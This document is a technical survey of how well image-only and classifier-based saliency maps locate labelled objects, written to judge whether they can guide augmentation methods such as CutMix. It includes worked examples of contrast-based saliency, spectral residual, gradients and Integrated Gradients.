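# Saliency maps as a guide to choosing training content, and how reliably they locate the labelled object

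## Image labels, random patches and the case for a location prior

A saliency map scores each pixel or region of an image by how much it stands out or how much it matters to a model. People who train image classifiers sometimes use these maps to decide which part of a training image to keep when they crop it or combine it with another image. They want to keep the labelled object, and the highest-scoring pixel is a quick guess at its location. The guess can be wrong, and even a correct guess may not produce a better classifier.

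### What a label leaves out

A classifier is a program that assigns an image to one class from a fixed list. It learns from images that people have already labelled, and the standard collection is ImageNet. Its main training set has 1,281,167 photographs in 1,000 classes, with one label per photograph (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). A photograph labelled "ox" contains an ox, but the label doesn't give the ox's position or size, or identify anything else in the frame. *Re-labeling ImageNet* (Yun, Oh and colleagues, 2021) shows an example in which only the ox is the labelled object, although the barn and fence near it are also ImageNet classes.

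Unlike image labels, bounding boxes and pixel masks record where an object is. A bounding box is the smallest upright rectangle that contains every visible part of the object. A pixel mask marks exactly which pixels belong to the object, so it leaves out the background in the corners of the box. Both take longer to make than a label. For Pascal VOC, which is smaller than ImageNet and has 20 classes, *What's the Point* (2015) estimates 20 seconds an image for labels, at one second per class, and 239.7 seconds for full masks, mostly because each object takes 79 seconds to outline and an image has 2.8 objects on average. *Budget-aware Semi-Supervised Semantic and Instance Segmentation* (2019) estimates 38.1 seconds an image for boxes, using a faster drawing method that takes 7 seconds a box. ImageNet has boxes for all of its 50,000 validation images but for only about 40% of its training images.

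For the remaining images, a training method that depends on the object's location has to rely on a guess. A guess made before training on the image is a location prior. Saliency is one source of location priors, but no longer the only one that takes little compute. *OA-CutMix* (Nauen, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) used SAM3, a model that outlines whatever a text prompt describes, to make masks for 100,000 small images in 152 minutes on one H100 processor. At that rate, the whole ImageNet training set would take about a day and a half. The argument that masks take too many resources to make is therefore weaker than it was when most saliency-guided methods appeared.

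### Mixup and CutMix

Location matters because classifiers rarely train on whole, unaltered images. Data augmentation makes extra training examples by altering existing ones. The most common alteration is the random crop, which keeps a random rectangle of the image, enlarges it to a standard size and leaves the label unchanged. Other methods combine two images. Mixup, introduced by Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), averages two images pixel by pixel, with weight λ on one and 1 − λ on the other, and averages their labels with the same weights.

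CutMix, from Yun, Han and colleagues (2019), in *CutMix*, pastes instead of blending. It takes a target image and a source image, both at random, and proceeds as follows:

1. Draw a number λ uniformly between 0 and 1.
2. Form a rectangle whose width and height are √(1 − λ) times those of the image, so that its area is a fraction 1 − λ of the whole, and centre it on a random point.
3. Clip off any part of the rectangle that hangs over the edge, and reset λ to the exact fraction of the target image that will remain visible.
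4. Copy the pixels inside the rectangle from the source image to the same place in the target image.
5. Give the result the label λ × (target label) + (1 − λ) × (source label).

None of these steps depends on what either image contains, but CutMix still improves accuracy. On ImageNet, the error of ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, fell from 23.68% with ordinary training to 21.40% with CutMix, compared with 22.58% with Mixup.

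The complaint is that the mixed label can include an object that the mixed image doesn't show. Suppose we paste a 100 by 100 pixel rectangle from a cat photograph into a dog photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. The rectangle covers about 20% of the area, so the mixed label is 80% dog and 20% cat. If the rectangle came from the carpet behind the cat, the label is still 20% cat, even though the image shows only a dog and a square of carpet. Training then penalises the right answer. The usual loss is −0.8 ln p(dog) − 0.2 ln p(cat), where p is the probability the classifier assigns. A classifier that assigns 99% to dog and 1% to cat has a loss of 0.93, while one that assigns 80% to dog and 20% to cat has a loss of only 0.50.

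*SaliencyMix* (Uddin, Monira and colleagues, 2020) gives the same dog and cat proportions as a reason to choose the patch by saliency. *ResizeMix* (Qin, Fang and colleagues, 2020) calls the fault "label misallocation", meaning that the mixed image's label gives a share to a class whose object is not in the pasted patch.

### How often random crops and patches miss

Several papers assert that random crops often miss the object, but few measure how often. For instance, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2022) illustrate the problem with example crops in *Crafting Better Contrastive Views for Siamese Representation Learning* but give no rate.

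Yun and colleagues (2021) took 100 random crops from each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, with each crop covering between 8% and 100% of the image, and compared every crop with the human-drawn boxes. Eight per cent of the crops did not overlap the labelled object's box. Only 23.5% had an intersection-over-union above 50%, meaning that the crop and box shared more than half of the area they covered together.

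The 8% figure is more useful, though it probably understates how many crops miss the object, since a crop that catches only an empty corner of the box counts as an overlap. The 23.5% figure is less alarming than it sounds, because it is based on intersection-over-union, which can be low even when the object fills the crop. According to Russakovsky and colleagues, the object in an average ImageNet class fills 35.8% of the picture. For an object of that size, even the uncropped image has an intersection-over-union of only 36%, and a small crop entirely within the object scores lower still.

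Nauen and colleagues provide the best measurement for CutMix patches. They used SAM3 to outline the labelled object in ImageNet images, then counted object pixels after mixing. In 13.3% of mixed images, the pasted patch contained none of the source image's object, yet the source's class received 15.3% of the label on average. In a further 3.7%, the patch completely hid the target image's object, yet the target's class kept 45.4% of the label on average. Together, these cases mean that a little under 4% of all the label weight CutMix assigns goes to classes with no visible object.

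Partial errors are more common. Labels based on area and labels based on visible object pixels differed by an average of 21.5 percentage points. Complete misses are most common for small objects. The main text reports a rate of 33% for the smallest fifth of objects and 40% for the smallest tenth, but the appendix gives about a third for the smallest tenth. SAM3's mistakes also affect these counts. It found the object with confidence in 80.9% of ImageNet images and found nothing in 1.6%.

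ImageNet is also an easy case for random cropping. Mishra, Shah and colleagues (2021) point out in *Object-aware Cropping for Self-Supervised Learning* that its objects tend to be large and central, so a random crop usually keeps most of them, whereas images in collections such as OpenImages and COCO have several small, scattered objects. A miss rate measured on ImageNet is therefore not a reliable estimate for those collections.

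### Whether a miss does harm

*Data Augmentation using Random Image Cropping and Patching for Deep CNNs* (2018) argues that a background patch can help training even when it carries an object's label, such as a patch of carpet labelled "cat". The method joins crops from four images, and some of the crops contain only background. The classifier then learns which backgrounds go with which classes, which helps because sky, for example, suggests a plane or a bird and rules out many other classes. When a patch is too small to be informative, the classifier can ignore it, and the stray label weight acts like label smoothing, a standard technique that takes a little weight off the correct class to curb overconfidence.

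Uddin and colleagues accept that the classifier may learn the background, but they object to this because it may then identify the class by its background. The disagreement is partly about test images. A learned link between planes and sky helps the classifier if the planes in the test set are flying, but hurts it if they are parked in a hangar.

Experiments on crop size give some support to each side. *DeiT III* (2022) reports that standard random crops in many cases lose the labelled object, and that a gentler crop that keeps much more of the picture brought a significant gain on ImageNet-21k, which is about ten times larger than ImageNet-1k. The gentler crop also preserves the image's proportions and varies less, so the gain may not come from keeping the labelled object in the crop.

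Chou (2026), in *You May Be Running the Wrong Inception Crop*, trained 522 small vision transformers on ImageNet under different cropping rules. With 30 passes through the data, raising the smallest allowed crop from 2.5% of the image to 25% raised accuracy from 67.08% to 69.67%. With 300 passes, the same change lowered accuracy from 79.80% to 78.86%. Chou did not check which crops contained the object, but crops of 2.5% must miss it more often than crops of 25%. In long training runs, the variety added by smaller crops can therefore outweigh any harm from these misses.

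Knowing the true location of objects does not always help either. Mishra and colleagues trained a network without labels, by making it produce similar outputs for two crops of the same image, on a subset of OpenImages with about 12 objects per picture. Training on ordinary random crops gave a mean average precision of 49.8 out of 100, while training on crops taken inside human-drawn object boxes gave 45.3. The score rose to 58.6 when one crop came from a likely object region and the other from a slightly larger region around it, which suggests that the network needs information from the object's surroundings.

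The best evidence for a location prior comes from Nauen and colleagues, who used their masks to correct CutMix's labels without changing its images. Averaged over six combinations of model and dataset, accuracy rose from 74.02% to 75.92% for DeiT, a vision transformer, and from 75.27% to 76.28% for ResNet. Using boxes instead of masks kept roughly two thirds of the gain, so most of it did not depend on an exact outline.

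In one control, however, they gave each image a mask from an image of another class, which destroys the location information. On TinyImageNet, a dataset of small images, these wrong masks still produced between a fifth and three fifths of the gain, depending on the model and the labelling formula. Part of the improvement therefore comes from changing the spread of label weights, regardless of where the object is.

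### Two kinds of saliency map

The phrase "saliency map" covers two computations. Image-only saliency predicts what will draw a viewer's eye, using the picture without any class label. Many such methods detect regions that contrast with their surroundings in colour or brightness; others are networks trained on examples of eye-catching objects. A red ball on grass scores high whether the label is "ball", "lawn" or "dog".

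An attribution map requires a trained classifier and a chosen class. It scores how much each part of the image contributes to the classifier's output for that class, so the same photograph yields one map for "dog" and another for "ball". Although the map is specific to a class, it shows what the classifier relies on, which may not be the labelled object. If the classifier recognises boats by the water, the water may score highest.

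Papers on training methods use "saliency" for both image-only maps and attribution maps. Uddin and colleagues use image-only maps, saying they need something that works without knowing the label. Qin and colleagues use attribution maps from Grad-CAM, which computes them from a classifier's internal activity. A result about one kind of map may not hold for the other.

### What a saliency-guided method assumes

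A method that cuts its patch around the saliency peak, the pixel with the highest score, depends on four assumptions that researchers can test separately.

The peak must lie on some object, not on a shadow, a caption or a patch of bright sky. Masks for every object in the picture are enough to check this, without any training.

The peak of a saliency map must fall on the labelled object. In a picture labelled "ox" that also shows a barn and a fence, a peak on the barn is a miss. Prominence is an imperfect guide to the labelled object. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), which drew new boxes for ImageNet, found that in about 10% of cases classifiers failed on the largest object in an image but succeeded on a smaller or less salient one. The usual test of a saliency map's accuracy is the pointing game, which counts how often the peak falls inside the annotated object. Its scores need a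 baseline, because a pixel picked at random lands in a box that fills 35.8% of the image 35.8% of the time.

The patch around the peak must contain enough of the labelled object to justify its share of the label. If the peak falls on a bird that fills 4% of the photograph, and the patch covers half the photograph, then at most 8% of the patch is bird, but "bird" gets 50% of the label.

There is no settled rule for how much of the label a visible object should get. Nauen and colleagues tried two rules, one comparing the number of visible object pixels from each image and the other comparing the fraction of each object that remains visible. If all 2,000 pixels of a bird are pasted beside a dog that keeps 18,000 of its 20,000 pixels, the bird gets 10% of the label under the first rule and 53% under the second. The second rule worked better for training from scratch, while the first was slightly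 better for fine-tuning ResNet models already trained on other images.

Finally, choosing patches by saliency must produce a better classifier than choosing them at random. Testing this requires training runs that differ only in how patches are chosen. Qin and colleagues made this comparison using Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, a set of very small images, and random patches did better by no more than a tenth of a percentage point. They attribute this to variety, since salient patches keep coming from the same small region of an image, while random ones eventually cover all of it. If they are right, choosing patches by saliency might not improve the classifier even when the map always locates the labelled object.

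## Saliency maps computed from the image alone

Image-only saliency began as a theory of human vision. In *Selecting One Among the Many*, Koch and Ullman (1984) started from the view that people see in two stages. A fast stage registers simple features across the whole scene at once, and a slower one examines a single place at a time and recognises objects. They proposed that, before recognising anything, the visual system chooses the next place to examine by its conspicuity, meaning how much it differs from its neighbours. A red blob is conspicuous among green blobs but not among other red ones.

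Their scheme, later published as *Shifts in selective visual attention*, uses separate maps for colour, orientation, movement and other simple features. A "saliency map" combines these into one score for each location, and a network then selects the highest-scoring location.

### Contrast at several scales

*A Model of Saliency-Based Visual Attention for Rapid Scene Analysis* (Itti, Koch and Niebur, 1998) turned the scheme into a program for ordinary photographs. The program makes eight copies of the image, each half the width and height of the one before. Scale 0 is the original, and scale 8 is 1/256 of its width and height. One pixel at a coarse scale averages a wide area of the original, so subtracting a coarse copy from a fine one measures how much each spot differs from its surroundings. The program does this for six pairs of scales, with the fine scale c equal to 2, 3 or 4 and the coarse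 scale s equal to c + 3 or c + 4.

Each brightness contrast map is |I(c) ⊖ I(s)|, where ⊖ means enlarging the coarse copy to the size of the fine one and subtracting pixel by pixel. This gives six maps. Comparing red with green and blue with yellow in the same way gives another 12, and filters that respond to edges at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees give 24 more.

If the program simply added these 42 maps, noise in most of them could drown out an object that stands out strongly in only a few. The program therefore gives more weight to maps with one dominant peak. It rescales each map to a range of 0 to M, finds the average m of all the local peaks except the highest, and multiplies the whole map by (M − m)². If M is 10, a map whose other peaks average 2 gets a weight of 64, while a map whose other peaks average 9 gets a weight of 1. The program then merges the maps into one each for brightness,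 colour and orientation, weights these three by the same method, and averages them.

The final map is coarse. It is at scale 4, so each cell covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels, and a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels gets a map of only 14 by 14 cells.

Itti and colleagues had no reference data for scoring the program on photographs, but they reported that most of the places it selected were objects of interest, such as faces, flags and vehicles. In one example, it selected an orange telephone box first. On artificial arrays, the first item it selected was always the one that differed from the rest in colour, brightness, orientation or size.

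Later tests on such arrays were less favourable to saliency models in general. In *Do Saliency Models Detect Odd-One-Out Targets?*, Kotseruba, Wloka and colleagues (2020) ran 20 models on 2,514 grids of 49 items, each with one item of a different colour, orientation or size. They took each map's peak, blanked out a small circle around it, moved to the next peak, and counted the steps needed to reach the odd item. Within 25 steps, most models found fewer than half of the odd items, whereas checking 25 of the 49 items in random order would find about half. Items of a different size were the hardest to find, even for models that compare several scales, including the one by Itti and colleagues. People looking at a similar but separate set of 51 patterns found 98% of the odd items, after an average of 13 fixations (pauses of the eye on one spot).

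### The spectral residual

Hou and Zhang (2007), in *Saliency Detection*, instead tried to remove the background and keep whatever was left. The method's inventor explains on the web page *Spectral Residual* that this was because different salient objects seemed to have no property in common, but backgrounds did.

It relies on the Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of waves of different spacings and directions. Each wave has an amplitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which fixes where its crests fall. Li, Levine and colleagues (2011), in *Saliency Detection Based on Frequency and Spatial Domain Analysis*, write out the formulas, and the web page gives the settings:

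1. Convert the image to grey and shrink it to 64 by 64 pixels. Call the result f.
2. Take its Fourier transform F(f), and split this into the amplitude A = |F(f)| and the phase P.
3. Take the logarithm of the amplitude, L = ln A.
4. Subtract the local average, R = L − h ∗ L, where h ∗ L replaces each value of L with the mean of the 3 by 3 block around it. R is the spectral residual.
5. Put the residual back together with the original phase, reverse the transform and square the result: S = |F⁻¹[exp(R + iP)]|².
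6. Blur S with a small disc and rescale it to run from 0 to 1.

For example, suppose a row of 64 stripes alternates between dark (0) and bright (1), and someone paints the dark stripe at position 20 bright. The painted stripe is only as bright as the 32 original bright ones, so brightness alone can't single it out.

In the Fourier transform of this row, the wave for overall brightness has an amplitude of 33 and the wave for the alternation has an amplitude of 31. The other 62 waves each have an amplitude of 1 and come from the painted stripe. The logarithms of these amplitudes are 3.50, 3.43 and 0. Because the row has only one dimension, the local average covers three neighbouring values. Subtracting it leaves 2.33 and 2.29 for the two strong waves, about −1.2 for the waves right beside them, and 0 for the rest. Undoing the logarithm gives the strong waves amplitudes of 10.3 and 9.9, less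 than a third of their original values, while most of the others stay at 1.

The regular pattern has faded, but the waves from the painted stripe have kept most of their strength, and their phases make them all crest at position 20. After the inverse transform and squaring, the painted stripe scores 0.87, the other bright stripes 0.10 and the dark ones less than 0.01. Blurring over three stripes lowers the peak to 0.36, and no score beyond its immediate neighbours is higher than 0.07.

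Li and colleagues argue that the residual contributes little. They replaced it with random noise that had the same average and maximum and got nearly the same map, which implies that the map depends mostly on the phase. The striped row supports this. If we skip the subtraction and set all 64 amplitudes to 1, the painted stripe scores 0.94 and the other bright stripes only 0.001.

Natural images have most of their amplitude in broad, slowly changing waves, so evening out the amplitudes strengthens fine detail. According to Li and colleagues, the method behaves much like a blurred edge detector, highlighting outlines and textured areas, and works only for small salient regions on uncluttered backgrounds.

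The method's inventor didn't expect it to find whole objects reliably. The web page describes its output as "proto-objects", which may not be actual objects, and leaves identifying them to a later stage. It calls the method's failure on some test patterns "rather encouraging", because people's early vision is thought to miss the same patterns. A training method that cuts patches around the saliency peak has no later stage to identify the object.

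### Colour distance and trained networks

The frequency-tuned method, from Achanta, Hemami and colleagues, in *Frequency-tuned Salient Region Detection*, is simpler still. It blurs the image slightly to remove noise and fine texture, then scores each pixel by the distance between its colour and the average colour of the whole image:

S(x, y) = ‖I_mean − I_blurred(x, y)‖

The colours are in Lab, a system that separates lightness from two colour axes. The method never shrinks the image, so its map has full resolution and sharp object boundaries. On 1,000 photographs with hand-drawn outlines of the salient object, it outlined the objects more accurately than five earlier methods, including the spectral residual and the model by Itti and colleagues. The Itti model's highest-scoring pixels covered only a small part of the salient regions but fell well inside them, which is an advantage for choosing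 patches.

Montabone and Soto designed their method in 2010 to detect people quickly, using features derived from a model of visual saliency. It was later adapted to general saliency detection. Uddin and colleagues chose it for SaliencyMix after trying four detectors in training.

Salient-object networks learn from examples instead of following a fixed formula for contrast. BASNet (2019), one of the four methods Uddin and colleagues tried, first predicts a map and then refines it, with a training loss that rewards accurate boundaries. Its input must be 224 by 224 pixels, so images of other sizes have to be resized and the map scaled back. Uddin and colleagues preferred untrained methods because they considered such networks biased towards their training data and limited to particular kinds of object.

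High benchmark scores can also depend on easy pictures. *What is a salient object?* (2014) defines the most salient object as the one that attracts the largest share of fixations. The performance of eight leading models of the time fell by 40% to 70% on the paper's new datasets, whose scenes contain several objects.

### Saliency without a label

None of these methods, trained or untrained, uses the class label, so an image-only map can locate the labelled object only to the extent that people tend to photograph and name things that stand out. Its accuracy therefore depends on the image collection as well as the detector.

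Elazary and Itti (2008), in *Interesting objects are visually salient*, measured part of this connection on LabelMe, a collection of 24,863 photographs in which people had outlined 74,454 objects. The peak of an image-only map fell inside an outlined object in 43% of the photographs, compared with 21% expected by chance. At least one of the top three locations did so in 76%, compared with 43% by chance. The map is clearly informative, but its peak missed every outlined object in more than half the photographs. Some of those misses may have landed on objects that nobody had outlined. However, a hit on any of about three objects per photograph counted as a success, which is an easier test than finding the one object that a label names.

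### Objects, contrast and the centre of the picture

Most of the older methods aim to predict where people look, so their value as location priors depends partly on whether people look at objects or at contrast. Einhäuser, Spain and Perona (2008), in *Objects predict fixations better than early saliency*, tracked people's eyes as they viewed 93 photographs of everyday scenes and, after each one, asked them to name the objects they had seen. A map of the named objects, weighted by how often people recalled them, predicted fixations better than a contrast-based saliency map. They concluded that contrast affects attention only indirectly, through the objects people recognise. They also found that saliency, combined with the objects' positions, predicted which objects people named often. The second result is more encouraging for image labels, because a label is also a name someone gave to part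 of a picture.

In *Objects do not predict fixations better than early saliency*, Borji, Sihite and Itti (2013) reanalysed the data and found that newer saliency models predicted fixations better than the object maps did. In *Overt attention in natural scenes*, Stoll, Thrun and colleagues (2015) replied that those object maps were too crude because they treated every part of an object as equally likely to draw the eye. People tend to look near the middle of an object, so Stoll and colleagues gave each object a smooth probability distribution centred on its bounding box.

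They tested the new maps on 72 of the photographs with 24 new viewers. A map's score was the probability that it rated a spot where people looked in that photograph above a spot where people looked in other photographs, so guessing gives 50%. The object maps scored 67.2%, statistically indistinguishable from the best saliency model in the reanalysis. Combining the object maps with that model raised the score to only 69.4%, so contrast added little once the objects' locations were known.

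To separate the effect of objects from that of contrast, Stoll and colleagues then removed the colour and halved the contrast in the half of each picture where the object map was strongest. The objects were dull but still visible. The object maps then scored 63.0% at predicting fixations, compared with 56.6% for the saliency model. The gap was similar for another group of viewers who had no task. This supports the view that saliency maps predict gaze largely because objects in ordinary photographs happen to have high contrast. Contrast still seemed to affect which objects people looked at. In the unaltered photographs, people were more likely to look at objects with a higher saliency peak, even after allowing for the objects' size and distance from the centre.

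The object maps can't replace saliency maps in a training method, because someone has to outline the objects first. The dispute does show that a saliency map depends on a correlation between objects and contrast, which can fail in an individual picture.

Viewers also tend to look at the centre of a picture. Hayes and Henderson report in *Center bias outperforms image salience but not semantics in accounting for attention* that Tatler (2007) showed this tendency to be largely independent of the scene and the viewer's task. It may be partly a quick reaction to the picture appearing, since *The temporal evolution of the central fixation bias in scene viewing* (2016) reports that delaying the first eye movement weakens it.

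Many saliency models are themselves biased towards the centre of the image, which can make them seem better at using image content than they are. Hayes and Henderson measured this bias by averaging each of three models' maps over 459 photographs. Each average map shows the model's general bias towards certain positions, independent of any particular scene. They then compared how well the average maps and the models' full maps predicted where people looked in other photographs. In a memorisation task with 40 scenes, the full maps explained 8, 26 and 33 percentage points less of the variation in fixations than the average maps did, so the contrast information had made the predictions worse.

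Labelled objects also tend to be near the centre in collections such as ImageNet, so a saliency map that favours the centre can peak on one regardless of contrast. Tests of location accuracy therefore need controls that ignore the image, such as a blob at the centre. Kotseruba and colleagues suggest that a preference for the centre also explains the uneven results of SAM-ResNet, a trained network. It ranked first among the 20 models on their odd-one-out photographs but second to last on the grids, where the odd item was equally likely to be anywhere.

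### Typical errors

In a photo of a brown deer in brown grass with a yellow road sign behind it, the deer differs little from the grass in colour or brightness. The sign produces a strong, isolated peak in the colour maps, and the weighting step in the model by Itti and colleagues boosts that peak. They reported that their program quickly found traffic signs of many shapes and colours, although they hadn't designed it for that. If the photo is labelled "deer", this is a problem because the patch contains mostly sign.

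A busy background can have the same effect without any second object. Kotseruba and colleagues also collected 2,001 photographs in which one object differs from a group of similar ones, such as a single odd flower or egg. For the six models they report in detail, the highest saliency score anywhere in the background was on average between 1.07 and 3.08 times the highest score on the odd object. The models did better on objects that differed in colour than on those that differed only in shape, texture or size.

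Saliency maps locate the labelled object less reliably when the image contains many copies of it. In a photograph labelled "sheep" that shows 20 sheep and a red bucket, each sheep makes the others less unusual, so the peak is likely to fall on the bucket. This follows from how the methods define saliency. Itti and Koch (2001), in *Computational Modelling of Visual Attention*, list the finding that saliency depends on surroundings first among five trends in the field, and Li and colleagues say a good detector must suppress repeated patterns.

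When an object fills most of the frame, the background stands out more than the object does. The frequency-tuned formula scores each colour by its distance from the image's average colour. If an object of one flat colour covers a fraction p of the image, and the background is another flat colour at a distance D from it, the object scores (1 − p)D and the background scores pD. At 35.8%, the average coverage for an ImageNet class, the object scores 0.64D and the background 0.36D. At 70%, the object scores 0.30D and the background 0.70D, so the peak moves to the background. The switch comes at exactly half the frame here, but it won't for real objects, which have more than one colour.

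Methods that compare each spot with its immediate surroundings fail differently on large objects, because the middle of a large, even surface has no contrast with the area around it. Achanta and colleagues show an earlier method of this kind scoring a toy bear's eyes above the rest of the bear. The highest score is still on the bear, but a small patch cut around it may contain little more than an eye.

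## Saliency maps computed from a trained classifier

Unlike an image-only map, an attribution map can use the image's label, which is already available during training. A classifier computes a score for each class and then converts the scores into probabilities. Most attribution methods use the score S(x) of one chosen class for an image x.

*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that a map has thousands of unknown values but only one score to derive them from, so infinitely many maps fit the same prediction. Each method chooses among them using its own definition of importance, and these definitions differ enough to change where the map peaks.

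### Sensitivity, contribution and removal

Depending on the method, the peak of an attribution map can mark any of these:

- Sensitivity: the pixel where a small change would move the score most.
- Contribution: the pixel that accounts for the largest share of the score.
- Removal: the region whose removal would lower the score most.

These can be three different places even in a tiny model. Suppose an image has only three pixels, a, b and c, where 0 is black and higher values are brighter, and the classifier's score is

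S = max(0, 2a + b − 1) + 2.5 × min(1, c)

For an image with a = 1, b = 3 and c = 2, the score is 4 + 2.5 = 6.5. The score is most sensitive to pixel a. Brightening a by 0.1 raises the score by 0.2, while brightening b by the same amount raises it by 0.1. Brightening c doesn't change the score because its term has already reached its maximum.

Turning pixels black one at a time ranks them in a different order. The score falls by 2 without pixel a, by 3 without b and by 2.5 without c, so removing b has the largest effect.

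Contribution is harder to define. The three drops add up to 7.5, more than the whole score of 6.5, because a and b both count toward the same threshold. We therefore need a rule for splitting the score between the pixels. Integrated Gradients, a common rule that a later example works through, gives 1.6 to a, 2.4 to b and 2.5 to c, so c contributes the most.

None of the three necessarily locates the labelled object, because the classifier may rely on the background. In an example from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), the map for a photograph of a cabbage butterfly also highlights the leaf, and a patch cut around a peak on the leaf could miss the butterfly.

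### The input gradient and SmoothGrad

The simplest attribution map measures sensitivity directly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, compute it as follows:

1. Run the image through the classifier to get the score S. This is a forward pass.
2. Work backwards through the network to find the derivative of S with respect to every pixel value. This backward pass is the same procedure that training uses to adjust the network's weights, but it continues down to the image.
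3. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so it has three derivatives. Drop their signs and keep the largest:

M(i, j) = max over colours of |∂S/∂x(i, j, colour)|

In a linear classifier, S = w·x + b, the size of each weight in w shows how much its pixel matters. For very small changes to an image, a deep network behaves almost like a linear classifier whose weights are the derivatives of S with respect to the pixels.

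Computing one map takes one forward and one backward pass, about the same computation as one training step on that image. The map's peak is the pixel that needs the smallest change to produce a given change in the score. Simonyan and colleagues wrote that one can expect such pixels to lie on the object, but this doesn't follow from the formula. To locate objects, they used the top 5% of pixels, rather than just the peak, as samples of the object's colours. They then used a colour-based segmentation program to find the rest of the object, since the map might cover only its most distinctive part.

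Dropping the signs of the derivatives makes sense for photographs. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) explains that a white ball on a dark background has positive derivatives and a dark ball on a bright background has negative ones, although both are evidence for "ball".

Gradient maps tend to look noisy, with isolated bright pixels scattered across the image. Smilkov and colleagues suggest that this is because the derivatives change sharply over tiny distances. They followed one pixel's derivatives while changing an image too slightly for a person to notice, and the derivatives varied widely. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the maps of n noisy copies of the image:

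M_smooth(x) = (1/n) × [M(x + noise₁) + … + M(x + noiseₙ)]

The SmoothGrad paper recommends adding noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and reports little further improvement beyond 50 noisy copies of each image. This was judged by eye, because there are no reference maps to compare with. The map's peak still measures sensitivity, now averaged over images close to the original. With 50 copies per image, making maps for a whole training set takes about as much computation as training on it for 50 epochs.

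### Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients

A pixel's derivative shows what the next small change would do, but not how much the pixel has already added to the score. For a linear classifier, a pixel's contribution is its weight times its value. Gradient times input applies the same formula to any network:

R_i = x_i × ∂S/∂x_i

In the three-pixel model, the derivatives are 2, 1 and 0, so multiplying them by the pixel values gives 2, 3 and 0, which moves the peak from a to b. This takes no more computation than the plain gradient, but it assigns zero to c, which added 2.5 to the score before its term levelled off. It also assigns zero to any black pixel. Smilkov and colleagues note that the map would never highlight a black ball on a white background, even if the classifier correctly recognised the ball.

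Integrated Gradients, from Sundararajan and colleagues, deals with the levelling-off by following the score all the way up from a neutral starting image, the baseline x′, which is usually black:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

In practice, computing integrated gradients means fading the image in from the baseline in equal steps, taking the gradient at each step, averaging the gradients, and multiplying each pixel's average by the pixel's difference from the baseline.

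The faded versions of the three-pixel image have the values α, 3α and 2α, with α rising from 0 to 1. The first term of the score is zero until 2α + 3α passes 1, at α = 0.2, so the derivatives for a and b are 2 and 1 only over the last 80% of the range, and they average 1.6 and 0.8. Multiplying these averages by the pixel values of 1 and 3 gives 1.6 and 2.4. The derivative for c is 2.5 until 2α reaches 1, at α = 0.5, and zero after that, so it averages 1.25. Multiplying by the pixel value of 2 gives 2.5.

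| | a | b | c | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 1 | 3 | 2 | |
| Gradient | 2 | 1 | 0 | a |
| Gradient times input | 2 | 3 | 0 | b |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.6 | 2.4 | 2.5 | c |
| Drop when turned black | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | b |

The Integrated Gradients values add up to 6.5, the image's score minus the black baseline's score, so each value is a share of that difference. This property, called completeness, holds for any network that is differentiable almost everywhere. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the score difference. Each step needs its own backward pass, so one map takes as much computation as 20 to 300 plain gradient maps. A black pixel still gets zero if the baseline is black, and a different baseline can give a different map.

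Completeness alone doesn't determine how to divide the score. According to *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025), the values still add up correctly if the path from the baseline to the image isn't straight. For the score min(x₁, x₂) with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while the Shapley value, a rule from game theory, gives half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss this example and call the choice between the two results "somewhat subjective". They argued that only the straight path always treats interchangeable pixels equally, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) reports that later work found counterexamples to the method's uniqueness claims, and lists further conditions that do make it unique.

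### Guided backpropagation and relevance propagation

Some methods change the rules of the backward pass. Most image networks contain ReLUs, units that output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. In an ordinary backward pass, a derivative g passes back through a ReLU only if the unit's input z was positive. Guided backpropagation, from Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, adds a second condition:

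pass back g if z > 0 and g > 0; otherwise pass back 0

A guided backpropagation map looks sharper than a plain gradient map and takes the same amount of computation, but it isn't a true gradient. Suppose brightening a pixel by 1 raises the outputs of two units by 1 each, and the score adds 2 times the first unit's output and subtracts 3 times the second's. The true gradient is −1, so brightening the pixel lowers the score. Guided backpropagation discards the −3 and gives the pixel a value of 2.

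A high value therefore doesn't reliably measure any of the three quantities. *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) explains that a pixel stands out only if at least one path connects it to the output through active units and positive derivatives. These paths seem to depend little on the class. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) shows that, for a photograph of a cat and a dog, guided backpropagation gives nearly identical maps for the two classes. A training method that uses guided backpropagation loses the main advantage of attribution maps over image-only maps.

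Layer-wise relevance propagation divides up the score instead of passing back derivatives. In the version from Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, the output unit starts with a relevance equal to the score. Each unit k then passes its relevance R_k to the units i that feed into it, in proportion to what they contributed:

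R(i←k) = R_k × a_i w_ik / Σ_h a_h w_hk

Here a_i is the output of unit i and w_ik is the weight of its connection to unit k. Each unit adds up the relevance it receives and passes it on in the same way, until the relevance reaches the pixels. If a unit has a relevance of 10 and its two inputs contributed 6 and −1, they receive 12 and −2, which still total 10. The negative share marks evidence against the class. The process takes one forward and one backward pass, and the map's peak marks the largest contribution under this rule.

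The formula fails when the contributions add up to zero, so a common version adds a small constant ε to the denominator. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, proved that this version is equivalent to gradient times input when ReLUs are the network's only nonlinear units. In the three-pixel model, it therefore gives the pixels 2, 3 and 0 and assigns the remaining 1.5 of the score to the constants in the formula.

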